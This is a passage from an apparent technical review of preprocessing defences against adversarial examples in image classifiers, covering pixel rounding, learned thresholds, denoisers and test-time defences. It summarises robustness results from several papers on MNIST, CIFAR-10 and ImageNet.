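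Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, reached a related result when they studied how many training examples robustness requires. In their model, every pixel is −1 or +1, so thresholding at zero undoes any attack with a budget below 1. A classifier built from a single example is then robust if its inputs are thresholded first. Without thresholding, a linear classifier needs more examples as the number of pixels grows, and beyond a small attack budget no linear classifier is robust.

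### Checking every possible outcome

Rounding also makes it possible to prove robustness on individual images, because an attacked image can reach the classifier in only a limited number of forms. Let c* be the codeword nearest to pixel x[i]. An attack can move the pixel at most ε further from c* and at most ε closer to another codeword c, so the pixel can switch to c only if

‖x[i] − c‖ ≤ ‖x[i] − c*‖ + 2ε

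Let C(x[i]) be the set of codewords that satisfy this condition, which always includes c* itself. Whatever the attacker does within the budget, the rounded image belongs to

S(x) = { z : z[i] is in C(x[i]) for every pixel i }

If the classifier gives the true label to every image in S(x), no attack within the budget can succeed on x. With codewords 0 and 1, a pixel can round to either value when |x[i] − 0.5| ≤ ε, so an image with n such pixels has 2ⁿ rounded forms to check. An L-infinity budget lets each pixel move independently, so the attacker can reach all of these forms, and any that the classifier mislabels gives a successful attack.

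Chen and colleagues ran this check on all 10,000 MNIST test images, using the adversarially trained classifier with rounding added afterwards. They skipped images with too many forms and counted them as not certified.

| Budget ε | Most forms checked per image | Certified correct | Shown to fail | Too costly to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 98.1% | 1.9% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 2³⁰ | 97.43% | 2.14% | 0.43% |
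| 0.10 | 2³⁰ | 96.43% | 2.27% | 1.3% |
| 0.15 | 2²⁶ | 69.01% | 1.81% | 29.18% |
| 0.20 | 2²⁵ | 24.96% | 0.66% | 74.38% |
| 0.25 | 2²⁵ | 10.37% | 0.15% | 89.48% |
| 0.30 | 2²⁵ | 4.31% | 0.02% | 95.67% |

This is a strong result at ε = 0.1. It improves on the best earlier certificate that Chen and colleagues cite, 94.18%, which required a much more complicated method. It also places robust accuracy on these images within a narrow range, between 96.43% and 97.73%.

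At ε = 0.3, the certificate guarantees 4.31% robust accuracy and the BPDA attack leaves 97.32%, so the true figure could in principle lie almost anywhere between the two. The certified figure is low mainly because most images would take too much computation to check; the check found failures on only two of the 10,000 images. But the images that could be checked have the fewest grey pixels and are the easiest to defend, so they are weak evidence about the rest. For the 95.67% that were not checked, the evidence for robustness depends on how well BPDA searched an enormous number of combinations, and a better search might find many more errors.

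Schott and colleagues provide some independent evidence. They trained a network on rounded digits, without adversarial training, and attacked it in many ways, including some that use no gradients. Accuracy at ε = 0.3 fell to 67% under the most effective single attack and to 64% when they used the best attack for each image. The most comparable figure from Chen and colleagues is 80.91%. The networks differ, so the stronger attacks may explain only part of the gap, but both results show a large benefit from rounding. Schott and colleagues did not try rounding in front of an adversarially trained classifier, so their tests do not check the 97.32% figure.

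### Adversarial training learns thresholds by itself

When Mądry and colleagues looked inside their adversarially trained digit classifiers, they found that training had produced something close to a rounding preprocessor. The first layer had 32 filters, each meant to combine a small patch of neighbouring pixels, but the network used only three of them. Each of the three had a single non-zero weight, so it did not combine pixels at all. It only rescaled the image, and the next operation replaced negative values with zero:

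ReLU(αx − β)

The output is zero for every pixel darker than β/α, so an attacker's change to a dark pixel has no effect on the rest of the network unless it raises the pixel above that level. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, place the thresholds near 0.3 and 0.7. An attacker with a budget of 0.3 can raise a black pixel to at most 0.3 and lower a white one to no less than 0.7.

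Unlike rounding, the learned filters produce output that still varies with brightness above the threshold. If an attacker darkens a white pixel from 1 to 0.7, the later layers receive a different input, whereas rounding would restore the pixel to 1. This may partly explain why explicit rounding still helps a classifier that has already learned to threshold.

Building thresholds in by hand has had mixed results. Mądry and colleagues tried to copy these features into a network without adversarial training, and a simple PGD attack fooled it on every test image. Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer with two fixed filters, ReLU(x − ε) and ReLU(x − (1 − ε)), and came close to the best robustness then known at a smaller budget, ε = 0.1. The filters also greatly reduced the number of training images needed for robustness, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

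Thresholding filters alone are not a reliable measure of robustness. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) found them in another adversarially trained digit classifier, but found no consistent relation between how many a network had and how well it performed.

Another way to test the explanation is to change the digits themselves, without a preprocessor. In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) rounded the whole dataset to black and white before training, so the attacker started with images that had no grey edges. A training method that comes with a proof of robustness limited the error under attack to 3.00% on the rounded digits, compared with 37.70% on the originals. Blurring the digits instead made classifiers from ordinary adversarial training less robust, but barely changed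 the clean accuracy of naturally trained ones.

Ding and colleagues examined two other possible explanations. Black and white pixels leave the attacker less room, since a pixel value cannot go below 0 or above 1. But letting the attack leave that range made no noticeable difference. Rounding also moves images of different digits further apart. To test whether this explained the robustness, they reduced the contrast of the rounded digits until the distances matched those of blurred ones. The adversarially trained classifier for the rounded digits still kept its predictions under attack on 98.6% of images, compared with 91.3% for blurred ones. Neither explanation is enough, and they did not find a complete one.

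### Binarized digits under other attacks

The argument for rounding depends on the L-infinity limit. Schott and colleagues also tested an L2 limit of 1.5 and an L0 limit of 12. The L0 norm counts changed pixels, so this attacker can change any 12 pixels by any amount. The table gives accuracy under the best attack found for each image. ABS (analysis by synthesis), their own classifier, has a separate generative model for each digit and picks the digit whose model best accounts for the image.

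| Classifier | No attack | L-infinity 0.3 | L2 1.5 | L0 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturally trained | 99.1% | 0% | 8% | 19% |
| Naturally trained on rounded images | 98.5% | 64% | 3% | 38% |
| Adversarially trained (Mądry and colleagues) | 98.8% | 88% | 35% | 0% |
| ABS | 99.0% | 8% | 80% | 78% |
| ABS with rounding | 99.0% | 77% | 39% | 82% |

Rounding helps two very different kinds of classifier a lot under the L-infinity attack, but makes both worse under the L2 attack.

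The loss occurs because rounding turns a small change to a pixel into a large one, and an L2 attacker can concentrate the whole budget on the pixels that matter most. Without a preprocessor, the attacker has to change a black pixel by 1 to turn it white, so an L2 budget of 1.5 allows two such changes. With rounding, a change of 0.5 is enough, and the same budget allows nine, because √(9 × 0.5²) = 1.5. Grey pixels need even smaller changes.

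An L0 attacker can replace black with white, so the distance between the codewords gives no protection. Rounding still helped the ordinary network against this attack, which the separation argument does not explain. The adversarially trained classifier did worst, with 0%.

Learned thresholds also make L2 robustness hard to measure. Mądry and colleagues had reported good resistance to L2 attacks even at a budget of 4.5, and their PGD tests implied a median distance to an adversarial image of more than 5. Schott and colleagues reduced this median to 1.4 with the Boundary Attack, which uses only the classifier's decisions, not its gradients. Tramèr and Boneh had the same problem when they trained a digit classifier against L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks together. (The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels.) The classifier seemed robust to gradient-based L1 and L2 attacks, but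 its accuracy was only 52% once they added gradient-free attacks.

Even a correct L-infinity robustness score can reward the wrong behaviour. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) considers a toy digit classifier that rounds each pixel to black or white and is robust up to a budget of nearly 0.5. Changes within that budget can add or fade strokes until a person reads a different digit, but the rounded image stays the same. The classifier therefore confidently keeps the old label, and a standard robustness test counts this as a success.

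### Fashion-MNIST

Fashion-MNIST has the same format as MNIST, with ten classes of small greyscale images, but shows clothes and shoes. Fabric has shading, so many more pixels lie between black and white. Chen and colleagues tested pixel discretization on it at a budget of 0.1, a third of what they allowed on MNIST. The naturally trained classifier improved from 0% to 38.07%, about half the gain on MNIST, while the adversarially trained classifier fell from 71.53% to 66.52%.

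Chen and colleagues had better results on Fashion-MNIST when they chose codewords with k-medoids, a standard clustering method that uses actual pixel values as cluster centres. In the earlier version of their paper, they had dismissed such methods as performing poorly. When pixel values do not fall into separate groups, no codebook can keep them all far from a boundary, and codewords that represent the shades well may help more than codewords that are far apart.

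Ding and colleagues show that an image's shading matters more for robustness than what the image depicts. They ran an edge detector over Fashion-MNIST, which reduced each garment to a black-and-white outline. The outlines contain less information, and a naturally trained classifier's clean accuracy fell from 92.7% to 88.3%. But adversarial training on the outlines gave 86.6% robust accuracy, compared with 65.3% on the original images.

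## Why are the gains on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet smaller?

MNIST pixels are mostly black or white, with few greys in between. Colour photographs have no such gap. Chen and colleagues counted about 4 million distinct colours in the CIFAR-10 training images, and their plots of these colours show no clearly separate clusters. Many pixels therefore lie close enough to any boundary a preprocessor sets between two codewords for an attacker to push them across.

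A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the allowed values are a distance Δ apart and an image's values lie evenly between them. An attacker with a budget ε smaller than Δ can push a value up to the next level only if it lies within ε of the threshold. That is true of a fraction ε/Δ of the values, and each of them jumps by Δ. The average change is

(ε/Δ) × Δ = ε

which is what the attacker could achieve without any rounding. In the weighted-sum model of Goodfellow and colleagues, rounding evenly spread values therefore does nothing to weaken an attack, however many levels there are. Rounding helped on MNIST because only about 47 of the 784 pixels could flip in the median image. With evenly spread values, a budget of 0.3 would have reached about 470.

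Preprocessors do provide some robustness on colour images, because networks are not weighted sums and the colours in photographs are not perfectly even. But the gains are either small or come with a large drop in clean accuracy.

### Choosing codewords for colour images

Rounding each colour channel to k levels produces a regular grid of k³ colours, whatever colours the images contain. In a toy example from Chen and colleagues, each image is a single pixel, with a value near 0.6 in one class and near 1 in the other. Rounding to 0 or 1 turns every image into 1, while codewords at 0.6 and 1 would keep the classes apart.

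They therefore built codebooks from the training images. Each codeword is a full colour, and the preprocessor replaces every pixel with the nearest codeword. The codewords should be far apart, so that an attack rarely changes which codeword is nearest to a pixel (separability). They should also represent the real colours well enough for a classifier to stay accurate (representativity).

One method, density estimation, is the procedure from their MNIST proof, which repeatedly picks the most common remaining colour. On CIFAR-10, after picking each colour, they discarded pixels within 64 grey levels of it for codebooks of up to ten colours, 48 for 50 colours, and 16 for 100 or more. This keeps the codewords at least that far apart. But CIFAR-10 colours are densest along the line of greys from black to white, so the method picks its codewords there, and they represent vivid colours badly.

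The other method, k-medoids, starts with k randomly chosen pixels as codewords and computes

cost = Σ over pixels p of ( min over codewords c of d(p, c) )

where d is the sum of the differences in the three colour channels. It swaps a codeword for another pixel whenever the swap lowers the cost. This favours representativity and doesn't guarantee any distance between codewords. Other distance measures gave similar results, while the better-known k-means method did worse because it is sensitive to outliers.

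Neither method can create gaps between pixel values where the data have none. The MNIST proof covers perturbations of up to 8 grey levels only if the codewords are at least 26 levels apart and every pixel is within about 3 levels of a codeword. About 1,000 codewords fit into the colour cube at that spacing, but only 2% of possible colours are close enough to one of them.

### The CIFAR-10 results

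Each cell in the table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy. Chen and colleagues used BPDA against the preprocessors and PGD where there was no preprocessor, with different budgets for the two kinds of classifier. The rows with 10, 50 and 300 codewords use density estimation unless marked otherwise.

| Preprocessor | Natural (2/255, 40 steps) | Natural, retrained (2/255, 40 steps) | Adversarial (8/255, 40 steps) | Adversarial, retrained (8/255, 40 steps) |
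|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.01% / 4.20% | n/a | 87.25% / 45.50% | n/a |
| 2 levels per channel | 38.30% / 18.05% | 80.38% / 46.44% | 74.59% / 34.30% | 78.35% / 38.32% |
| 8 levels per channel | 83.66% / 9.12% | 92.27% / 28.13% | 86.51% / 46.80% | 87.24% / 46.89% |
| 32 levels per channel | 94.40% / 4.51% | 94.81% / 6.10% | 87.20% / 47.20% | 87.60% / 47.13% |
| 10 codewords | 42.70% / 16.40% | 81.60% / 43.40% | 78.30% / 34.70% | 81.00% / 43.80% |
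| 50 codewords | 67.70% / 12.50% | 89.70% / 37.10% | 84.30% / 39.50% | 84.80% / 43.80% |
| 300 codewords | 91.30% / 7.60% | 94.40% / 20.50% | 87.30% / 46.90% | 86.80% / 46.60% |
| 300 codewords (k-medoids) | 92.73% / 8.56% | 93.91% / 17.08% | 86.97% / 46.68% | 87.53% / 47.11% |

A naturally trained classifier gains little robustness from any preprocessor that leaves it accurate enough on clean images to be usable. With 300 codewords, robust accuracy rises from 4.20% to 7.60%. Using two levels per channel raises it to 18.05%, but clean accuracy is then only 38.30%.

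Retraining makes a much larger difference. On two-level images it raises robust accuracy to 46.44%, but clean accuracy is about 15 points lower than the undefended classifier's. The perturbation budget here is only 2/255, a quarter of the usual one.

The adversarially trained classifier improves from 45.50% to 47.20% at best. This 1.7-point gain is small enough that it may only reflect the attack being slightly less effective through the preprocessor.

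Choosing codewords from the data mainly protects clean accuracy. A regular grid with eight levels per channel has 512 colours, so it is a fair comparison for a codebook of 500. In front of the naturally trained classifier, clean accuracy is 91.21% with the codebook and 83.66% with the grid, but robust accuracy is almost the same (9.01% and 9.12%).

### The ImageNet results

Chen and colleagues tested on images from the 2017 competition that Xie and colleagues entered, rather than on the standard ImageNet test. The competition provided 1,000 development images and 5,000 test images. These seem to be easier than average, since the naturally trained classifier gets 94.5% of them right, compared with the 76% that Guo and colleagues started from. Every score is a multiple of 0.1%, as it would be in a test on 1,000 images. If they did use 1,000 images, differences of two or three points could be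 chance.

| Classifier and attack | Preprocessor | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural (1/255, 1 step) | None | 94.5% | 27.5% |
| Natural (1/255, 1 step) | 2 levels per channel | 50.8% | 24.4% |
| Natural (1/255, 1 step) | 8 levels per channel | 88.1% | 30.8% |
| Natural (1/255, 1 step) | 32 levels per channel | 94.4% | 27.3% |
| Natural (1/255, 1 step) | 10 codewords | 53.9% | 23.0% |
| Natural (1/255, 1 step) | 300 codewords | 89.3% | 34.8% |
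| Natural (1/255, 1 step) | 300 codewords (k-medoids) | 92.3% | 33.8% |
| Adversarial (4/255, 10 steps) | None | 96.4% | 5.2% |
| Adversarial (4/255, 10 steps) | 2 levels per channel | 56.2% | 11.9% |
| Adversarial (4/255, 10 steps) | 8 levels per channel | 94.0% | 12.9% |
| Adversarial (4/255, 10 steps) | 32 levels per channel | 96.4% | 8.4% |
| Adversarial (4/255, 10 steps) | 10 codewords | 62.6% | 7.5% |
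| Adversarial (4/255, 10 steps) | 500 codewords | 94.8% | 16.0% |
| Adversarial (4/255, 10 steps) | 300 codewords (k-medoids) | 94.9% | 12.2% |

The naturally trained classifier's gain, from 27.5% to 34.8%, comes from a very weak test in which the attacker took a single step and could change each value by only one grey level. BPDA often needs more steps than PGD, so a one-step BPDA attack probably overstates the preprocessor's contribution.

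The adversarially trained classifier improves more in relative terms, from 5.2% to 16.0%, but it was not very robust to begin with. It is an InceptionResNet-V2 network from the developers of ensemble adversarial training, which attacks training images with a single gradient step computed either on the network being trained or on other networks with fixed weights. Using other networks stops the trained one from merely learning to make its own gradients useless to an attacker, and it protects well against attacks computed on a different model. The method does not prepare the network for an attacker who knows the weights and takes ten steps.

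The classifier's clean accuracy of 96.4% is another sign of this, because it is higher than the naturally trained classifier's, and training against strong attacks usually lowers clean accuracy. The 16.0% is therefore weak evidence of what pixel discretization would add to a network trained with PGD. Today's best adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers are far more robust than this, even without a preprocessor.

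Chen and colleagues also tested German traffic signs, after removing very dark photographs. They used the same attack on the naturally and adversarially trained classifiers, 40 steps at 8/255, so these scores can be compared directly. With 50 codewords, the naturally trained classifier's robust accuracy rose from 7.83% to 26.42%, while its clean accuracy was 90.01%. This is a better trade-off than on CIFAR-10, perhaps because signs use a few distinct colours. But the adversarially trained classifier had 74.34% robust accuracy without a preprocessor, and rounding raised this only to 75.66%.

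### Why the best number of codewords depends on the classifier

On CIFAR-10, the naturally trained classifier is more robust with fewer codewords, while the adversarially trained one is more robust with more of them. Chen and colleagues explain that fewer codewords lie further apart, so the attacker can change fewer pixels. They suggest that images are already further from the adversarially trained classifier's decision boundary, so extra codewords give the attacker little help and represent the image better.

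With fewer levels per channel, jumps between levels are rarer but larger. If channel values were evenly spread, an attack that changes each value by up to 2 grey levels could push about 1.6% of them to a different quantization level with two levels per channel, 11% with eight and 49% with 32. The weighted-sum estimate treats a few large jumps and many small ones as equally harmful. But naturally trained networks are especially weak against small coordinated changes to most of the image, so they benefit when most values cannot move at all.

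An adversarially trained classifier was trained on exactly those small changes. With 32 levels per channel, a budget of 8 can move a value by at most one level, or 8.2 grey levels. This is almost the same as the change the classifier learned to withstand, so the preprocessor neither helps nor harms it much. With two levels, a value that flips changes by 255 grey levels, which its training never included. Using two levels lowers clean accuracy, and it also reduces the share of correctly classified images that survive the attack, from 52% without a preprocessor to 46%.

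The naturally trained ImageNet classifier does not follow the CIFAR-10 trend. Its robust accuracy is highest with 300 codewords, and with ten it falls below the accuracy without any defence. The attack is so weak that more than a quarter of the images are still classified correctly without a defence, and a coarse codebook causes more ordinary errors on these images than the attack errors it prevents.

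### Counting what an attacker can reach

Chen and colleagues also give a general argument for why discretization should fail on complex images. It starts from the fact that a preprocessor T sorts images into equivalence classes. Two images belong to the same class if T maps them to the same output, and the base classifier must then give them the same label.

1. Around almost any image, a naturally trained classifier has many tiny regions with different labels.
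2. To preserve clean accuracy, the preprocessor has to keep its equivalence classes small, so many of them lie within the attack budget.
3. It is then very likely that at least one of these classes has the wrong label, and the attacker only needs one.

They illustrate the trade-off with another one-pixel image. They divide the range from 0 to 1 into m equal stripes that alternate between two labels, and place k codewords on it. With ten stripes and two codewords, at 0.25 and 0.75, each codeword represents five stripes and its best label is right on three of them, so clean accuracy can't exceed 60%. With ten codewords, one in the middle of each stripe, clean accuracy can reach 100%, but an attacker who shifts the pixel by 0.1 always moves it into a stripe with the other label.

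For real images, they counted the classes within reach by multiplying the numbers of codewords that each pixel can reach. With a codebook of 300 colours, the median CIFAR-10 image has about 300²⁷⁶ reachable classes, or roughly 10⁶⁸⁴, compared with 2⁴⁷ for the median MNIST image. The CIFAR-10 figure corresponds to an average of between four and five reachable codewords for each of the 1,024 pixels, not to 276 pixels that can change.

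The CIFAR-10 count rules out the certificate that worked on MNIST, since no computer could check so many outcomes. The count is less convincing as an explanation of poor robustness. An attacker facing no preprocessor can choose among as many as 17³⁰⁷² images at a budget of 8, or about 10³⁷⁸⁰, and the adversarially trained classifier still gets 45.50% right. The number of outcomes therefore cannot explain the poor robustness without the first step of the argument, which is about the base classifier. Chen and colleagues limit their claim to naturally trained classifiers, but they assume the regions are tiny because the classifier is known to be weak, and do not measure them.

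The striped example has a related problem. Its stripes are in the data, so no classifier could be both accurate and robust there, with or without a preprocessor. In a photograph, perturbations within the usual budget don't change the object a person sees, so the stripes come from the classifier, and training it differently might remove many of them. The 46.44% after retraining on two-level images is hard to explain otherwise.

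The argument could also explain why robust accuracy is higher on training images than on test images. When Chen and colleagues adversarially retrained a classifier on CIFAR-10 images reduced to 50 colours, it reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on the training images but no more than 50% on the test images. They suggest that training corrects the labels of the equivalence classes around the training images, while attacks on test images reach different ones. But the gap also occurs without discretization. An adversarially trained network that Ding and colleagues tested on unaltered CIFAR-10 images had 90.3% robust accuracy on the training images and 43.2% on the test images.

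### Changing the dataset

Ding and colleagues provide a more direct test of whether pixel values matter. They altered CIFAR-10 itself, before training and before the attack, by pushing every value x towards 0 or 1:

x′ = ½ + ½ · sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p)

At p = 2 the image is unchanged, and at p = ∞ every channel value becomes 0 or 1. A value of 0.6 becomes 0.72 at p = 4 and 0.91 at p = 16. The table gives their results, using a separate network for each version of the dataset. The attack used 10 steps and a budget of 8/255.

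| Saturation level p | Natural training, clean | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lower contrast) | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
| 2 (original) | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% |
| 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |
| ∞ (two levels) | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |

Up to level 16, the clean accuracy of natural training falls by only about 2 points, so the images are still nearly as easy to classify, but robust accuracy rises by 36 points. On the blurred MNIST digits, robust accuracy instead fell from 95.1% to 83.1% at the strongest setting. Even brightening or darkening the CIFAR-10 photographs changed robust accuracy considerably. A robustness score therefore depends partly on how the camera or the dataset's creators processed the images.

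Ding and colleagues' attacker starts from an image that is already saturated, so these results don't measure the robustness of a preprocessor. Chen and colleagues let the attacker change the photograph before rounding. Both groups adversarially trained classifiers on two-level CIFAR-10 images, with similar clean accuracies (80.0% for Ding and colleagues and 78.35% for Chen and colleagues), but robust accuracy at 8/255 was 79.7% in the first study and only 38.32% in the second.

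The networks and the number of attack steps differ, but they are unlikely to account for 41 points. When every value is already 0 or 1, a change of 8 grey levels leaves it obviously black or white. In a photograph, the same change can push values near mid-grey across the threshold, and rounding then enlarges it to the full range. Two-level colour images are therefore fairly easy to defend, but it is difficult to produce one from a photograph that someone has already attacked.

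Ding and colleagues' data give another reason not to rely on counting. As on MNIST, they let the attack push pixel values outside the normal range. For fully saturated images, this makes the space of allowed changes 2³⁰⁷² times as large, but robust accuracy fell only from 79.7% to 79.4%.

### Later tests of simple filters

Some papers report far better results for rounding on colour images. Panda, Chakraborty and Roy (2019), in *Discretization based Solutions for Secure Machine Learning against Adversarial Attacks*, trained an AlexNet-type network on CIFAR-10 images with four levels per channel. Its accuracy was 82% on clean images and about 79% under attack at budgets of both 8/255 and 16/255. With adversarial training added, it scored 82.7% at both budgets.

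The second figure is higher than the best RobustBench entry's 75.28% at 8/255, which would be remarkable for a small network after 20 passes through the training data. Panda and colleagues used only a one-step attack, and doubling its budget caused no further errors, which Athalye and colleagues list as a sign that an attack is failing. When Chen and colleagues ran 40-step BPDA tests at a quarter of Panda and colleagues' smaller budget, retrained classifiers kept 46.44% accuracy with two levels and 28.13% with eight.

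Recent adaptive tests of simple filters have mostly confirmed the earlier failures. *DRIFT* (2025) evaluates JPEG compression in front of two convolutional networks and two vision transformers. Clean accuracy ranged from 45% to 81%, but robust accuracy was 0% for all four models under both PGD and AutoAttack, with BPDA and EOT, at a budget of 4/255.

In *GateDrain*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) studied a small network that classifies an image itself when its confidence is high and otherwise sends the image to a larger model in the cloud. The attacker tries to overload the cloud service by lowering the small network's confidence. They put twelve preprocessors that need no training in front of the small network and tested them on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. Adaptive attacks defeated all twelve. The study measured how many images went to the cloud rather than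 how many were misclassified, but the preprocessors failed in the same way.

Simple filters can do badly even when the attacker ignores them. *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems* (Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues, 2026) tested blurring, JPEG, median filtering, rounding, resizing, and blurring followed by JPEG. The tests used 500 small photographs that three networks all classified correctly, and a one-step attack on the network without a filter. The table gives the share of attacked images that each filter restored to the right label at the smallest attack budget, about an eighth of a grey level.

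| Preprocessor | ResNet50 | MobileNetV2 | EfficientNetB0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding to 4 bits | 52.2% | 16.3% | 0.2% |
| Blur, then JPEG | 31.2% | 26.0% | 0.0% |
| Strong blur | 29.1% | 17.6% | 0.4% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 22.1% | 18.3% | 0.6% |
| Resizing to half and back | 15.7% | 5.5% | 0.4% |

Mukta and colleagues attribute the differences to architecture. MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0, which are common on phones and cameras, filter each channel separately before mixing them, whereas ResNet50 does not. Three networks are too few to establish this, and EfficientNetB0's internal rescaling of its input distorted some of the other measurements. The preprocessing filters also considerably reduced accuracy on clean images. Rounding to 4 bits lowered EfficientNetB0's clean accuracy from 100% to 57.0%. The benefit would probably be even smaller against an adaptive attacker.

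Adding randomness to a filter gives somewhat better results. Stalder and colleagues trained an EfficientNet-B0 on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training and attacked it at about 8/255, using EOT. Bilateral filters, applied in both training and testing, raised its robust accuracy from 0.2% to 1.2%. Gaussian noise alone gave 12.0%, and noise followed by the filters gave 18.9%. The combination lowered clean accuracy from 74.5% to 67.9%.

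## Can preprocessing weaken an adversarially trained classifier?

Rounding CIFAR-10 images to two levels per channel lowered the robust accuracy of Chen and colleagues' adversarially trained classifier by 11 points. Learned denoisers are less crude and hardly affect clean accuracy, but they can lower robust accuracy far more.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) call this the robustness degradation effect in *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*. They tested three denoisers in front of already trained classifiers. APE-G is a generative network trained to erase perturbations. HGD is trained so that the classifier responds to a denoised image as it would to the clean one, and it won the 2017 contest in which Xie and colleagues came second. NRP is trained to purify images without using labels. The classifiers were ResNet-18 networks, adversarially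 trained with either the PGD method of Mądry and colleagues or one of three variants (TRADES, MMA and MART). The attacker knew the whole system and had a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 under a 40-step PGD attack, including results for JATP and JATP′, the remedy the researchers propose.

| Denoiser | Clean, PGD-trained | Robust, PGD-trained | Robust, MMA | Robust, MART |
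|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.38% | 43.29% | 43.56% | 48.54% |
| APE-G | 82.54% | 27.35% | 29.02% | 34.34% |
| NRP | 82.43% | 13.71% | 16.56% | 21.32% |
| HGD | 82.64% | 7.86% | 9.09% | 10.97% |
| JATP | 83.65% | 41.65% | 41.73% | 46.75% |
| JATP′ | 82.45% | 43.89% | 42.82% | 48.29% |

HGD removes more than three quarters of each classifier's robust accuracy, a loss that a developer who tested only clean images would miss. The TRADES classifier's accuracy under AutoAttack also fell, from 44.10% by itself to between 16% and 19% behind any of the three denoisers. The AutoAttack result overstates robustness with HGD, because a variant of PGD alone reduced accuracy to 12.66%.

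### How a denoiser can add to an attack

Zhou and colleagues give two causes, one of which is the training data. Developers usually train a denoiser on a fixed set of images that fool the classifier when no denoiser is used, so the denoiser is never trained on attacks that take it into account.

The other cause is that a denoiser is a neural network, so an attacker can fool it too. Under an adaptive PGD attack, the images' average L1 distance from the originals was 7.51 before denoising and 18.68 after. These figures appear to be average changes per colour value in grey levels, since 7.51 is just under the budget of 8. If so, the denoised images differed from the originals by more than twice the budget on average.

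This matters more for an adversarially trained classifier than for a naturally trained one. Suppose a preprocessor leaves clean images almost unchanged and magnifies the difference between any two images by at most a factor K:

‖T(z) − T(x)‖ ≤ K · ‖z − x‖

An attacker with budget ε can then change the classifier's input by up to about Kε. If K is 1 or less, adversarial training at ε has prepared the classifier for every such change. If K is 2.5, roughly the ratio of the two distances above, the attacker can make larger changes than the classifier was trained on. A naturally trained classifier loses little from this because it has almost no robustness to begin with.

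### Training the denoiser against the whole system

One possible fix is to train the denoiser on attacks that pass through it. Zhou and colleagues retrained APE-G and HGD this way with their original loss functions. Robust accuracy rose considerably but stayed below that of the classifier alone.

They then designed a new training method, Joint Adversarial Training based Pre-processing, or JATP. For each training image it does the following:

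1. Search within the budget for the change that moves the system's internal features furthest from those of the clean image. The search ignores labels, because attacks computed from labels can lead a defence to overfit to particular perturbations.
2. Pass the attacked image x̃ through the denoiser P and then the classifier.
3. Update only the denoiser, leaving the classifier's weights alone, to reduce the loss L = L_adv + β · ‖P(x̃) − x‖₂.

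The last term, with β = 3, trains the denoiser to return an image close to the original. L_adv penalizes wrong labels. It also penalizes differences between the features of the denoised attacked and denoised clean images, especially when the classifier is unsure of the clean image. Robust accuracy fell sharply without the adversarial terms. Removing the pixel term mainly made the denoiser less effective in front of classifiers it had not trained with.

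JATP does far less damage than the other denoisers, but it does not beat using no denoiser. With the PGD-trained classifier, it lowers robust accuracy by 1.6 points and raises clean accuracy by 1.3. With the TRADES classifier, accuracy under AutoAttack is 43.25%, compared with 44.10% without the denoiser. A variant, JATP′, trains the denoiser together with one classifier and then places it in front of others. This gains 0.6 points with the PGD-trained classifier and loses slightly with the MMA and MART ones. Zhou and colleagues note that the method so far applies only to denoisers.

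### Defences that optimize on each image

Some test-time defences run a small optimization on every incoming image. The optimization adjusts either the image itself, before classification, or the classifier's internal values.

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal et al., 2022) re-tested nine of these defenses on CIFAR-10, with attacks tailored to each one. The perturbation budget was 8/255, except for closed-loop control, where it was 2/255. In the first five rows of the table, the underlying classifier was already robust.

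| Defence | What it does to each image | Claimed | Re-tested | Classifier alone | Inference time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | Passes its features through a differential equation | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| HD | Shifts it to raise the loss summed over all classes | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Anti-adversary | Shifts it towards the label the classifier already prefers | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
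| AID-purifier | Shifts it until a second network rates it as clean | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Natural supervision | Shifts it to restore structure typical of ordinary images | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| ATLD+ | Shifts it one step, guided by a second network | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| ADP | Adds noise, then denoises with a generative model | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |
| SOAP | Shifts it until altered copies get similar outputs | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
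| Closed-loop control | Corrects its activations layer by layer | 50% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |

None of the five robust classifiers gained, and four lost between 1 and 5.5 points. Some of these losses are too small to mean much. With HD, one classifier lost 2 points and two others did not change. The loss from natural supervision is only 1 point, and Croce, Gowal and colleagues had to process images in batches of 50 instead of 512, which may have weakened the defence. The lack of any gain is the firmer result, especially for a defence that makes classification 407 times slower.

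The Anti-adversary defence shows most clearly why preprocessing may be unable to add robustness. It takes the classifier's best guess and changes the image to make the classifier more confident in that guess, so it cannot correct a wrong one. It does flatten the loss around each image, which obfuscates the gradients and explains the claimed accuracy of 79.2%. RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted labels, reduced accuracy to 66.6% both with and without the defence. Attacks computed on the bare classifier reduced it to 63.7% in both cases.

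Several of the inflated claims arose because AutoAttack's code returns an image unaltered when it cannot fool the classifier. SODEF's original evaluation ran AutoAttack on the underlying classifier and fed the resulting images to the defence. Since the underlying classifier was robust, most of the "attacked" images were clean. Repeating this test gave 60.9% accuracy. When Croce, Gowal and colleagues instead kept the most damaging change they could find for every image, even if it had not fooled the underlying classifier, accuracy fell to 52.2%.

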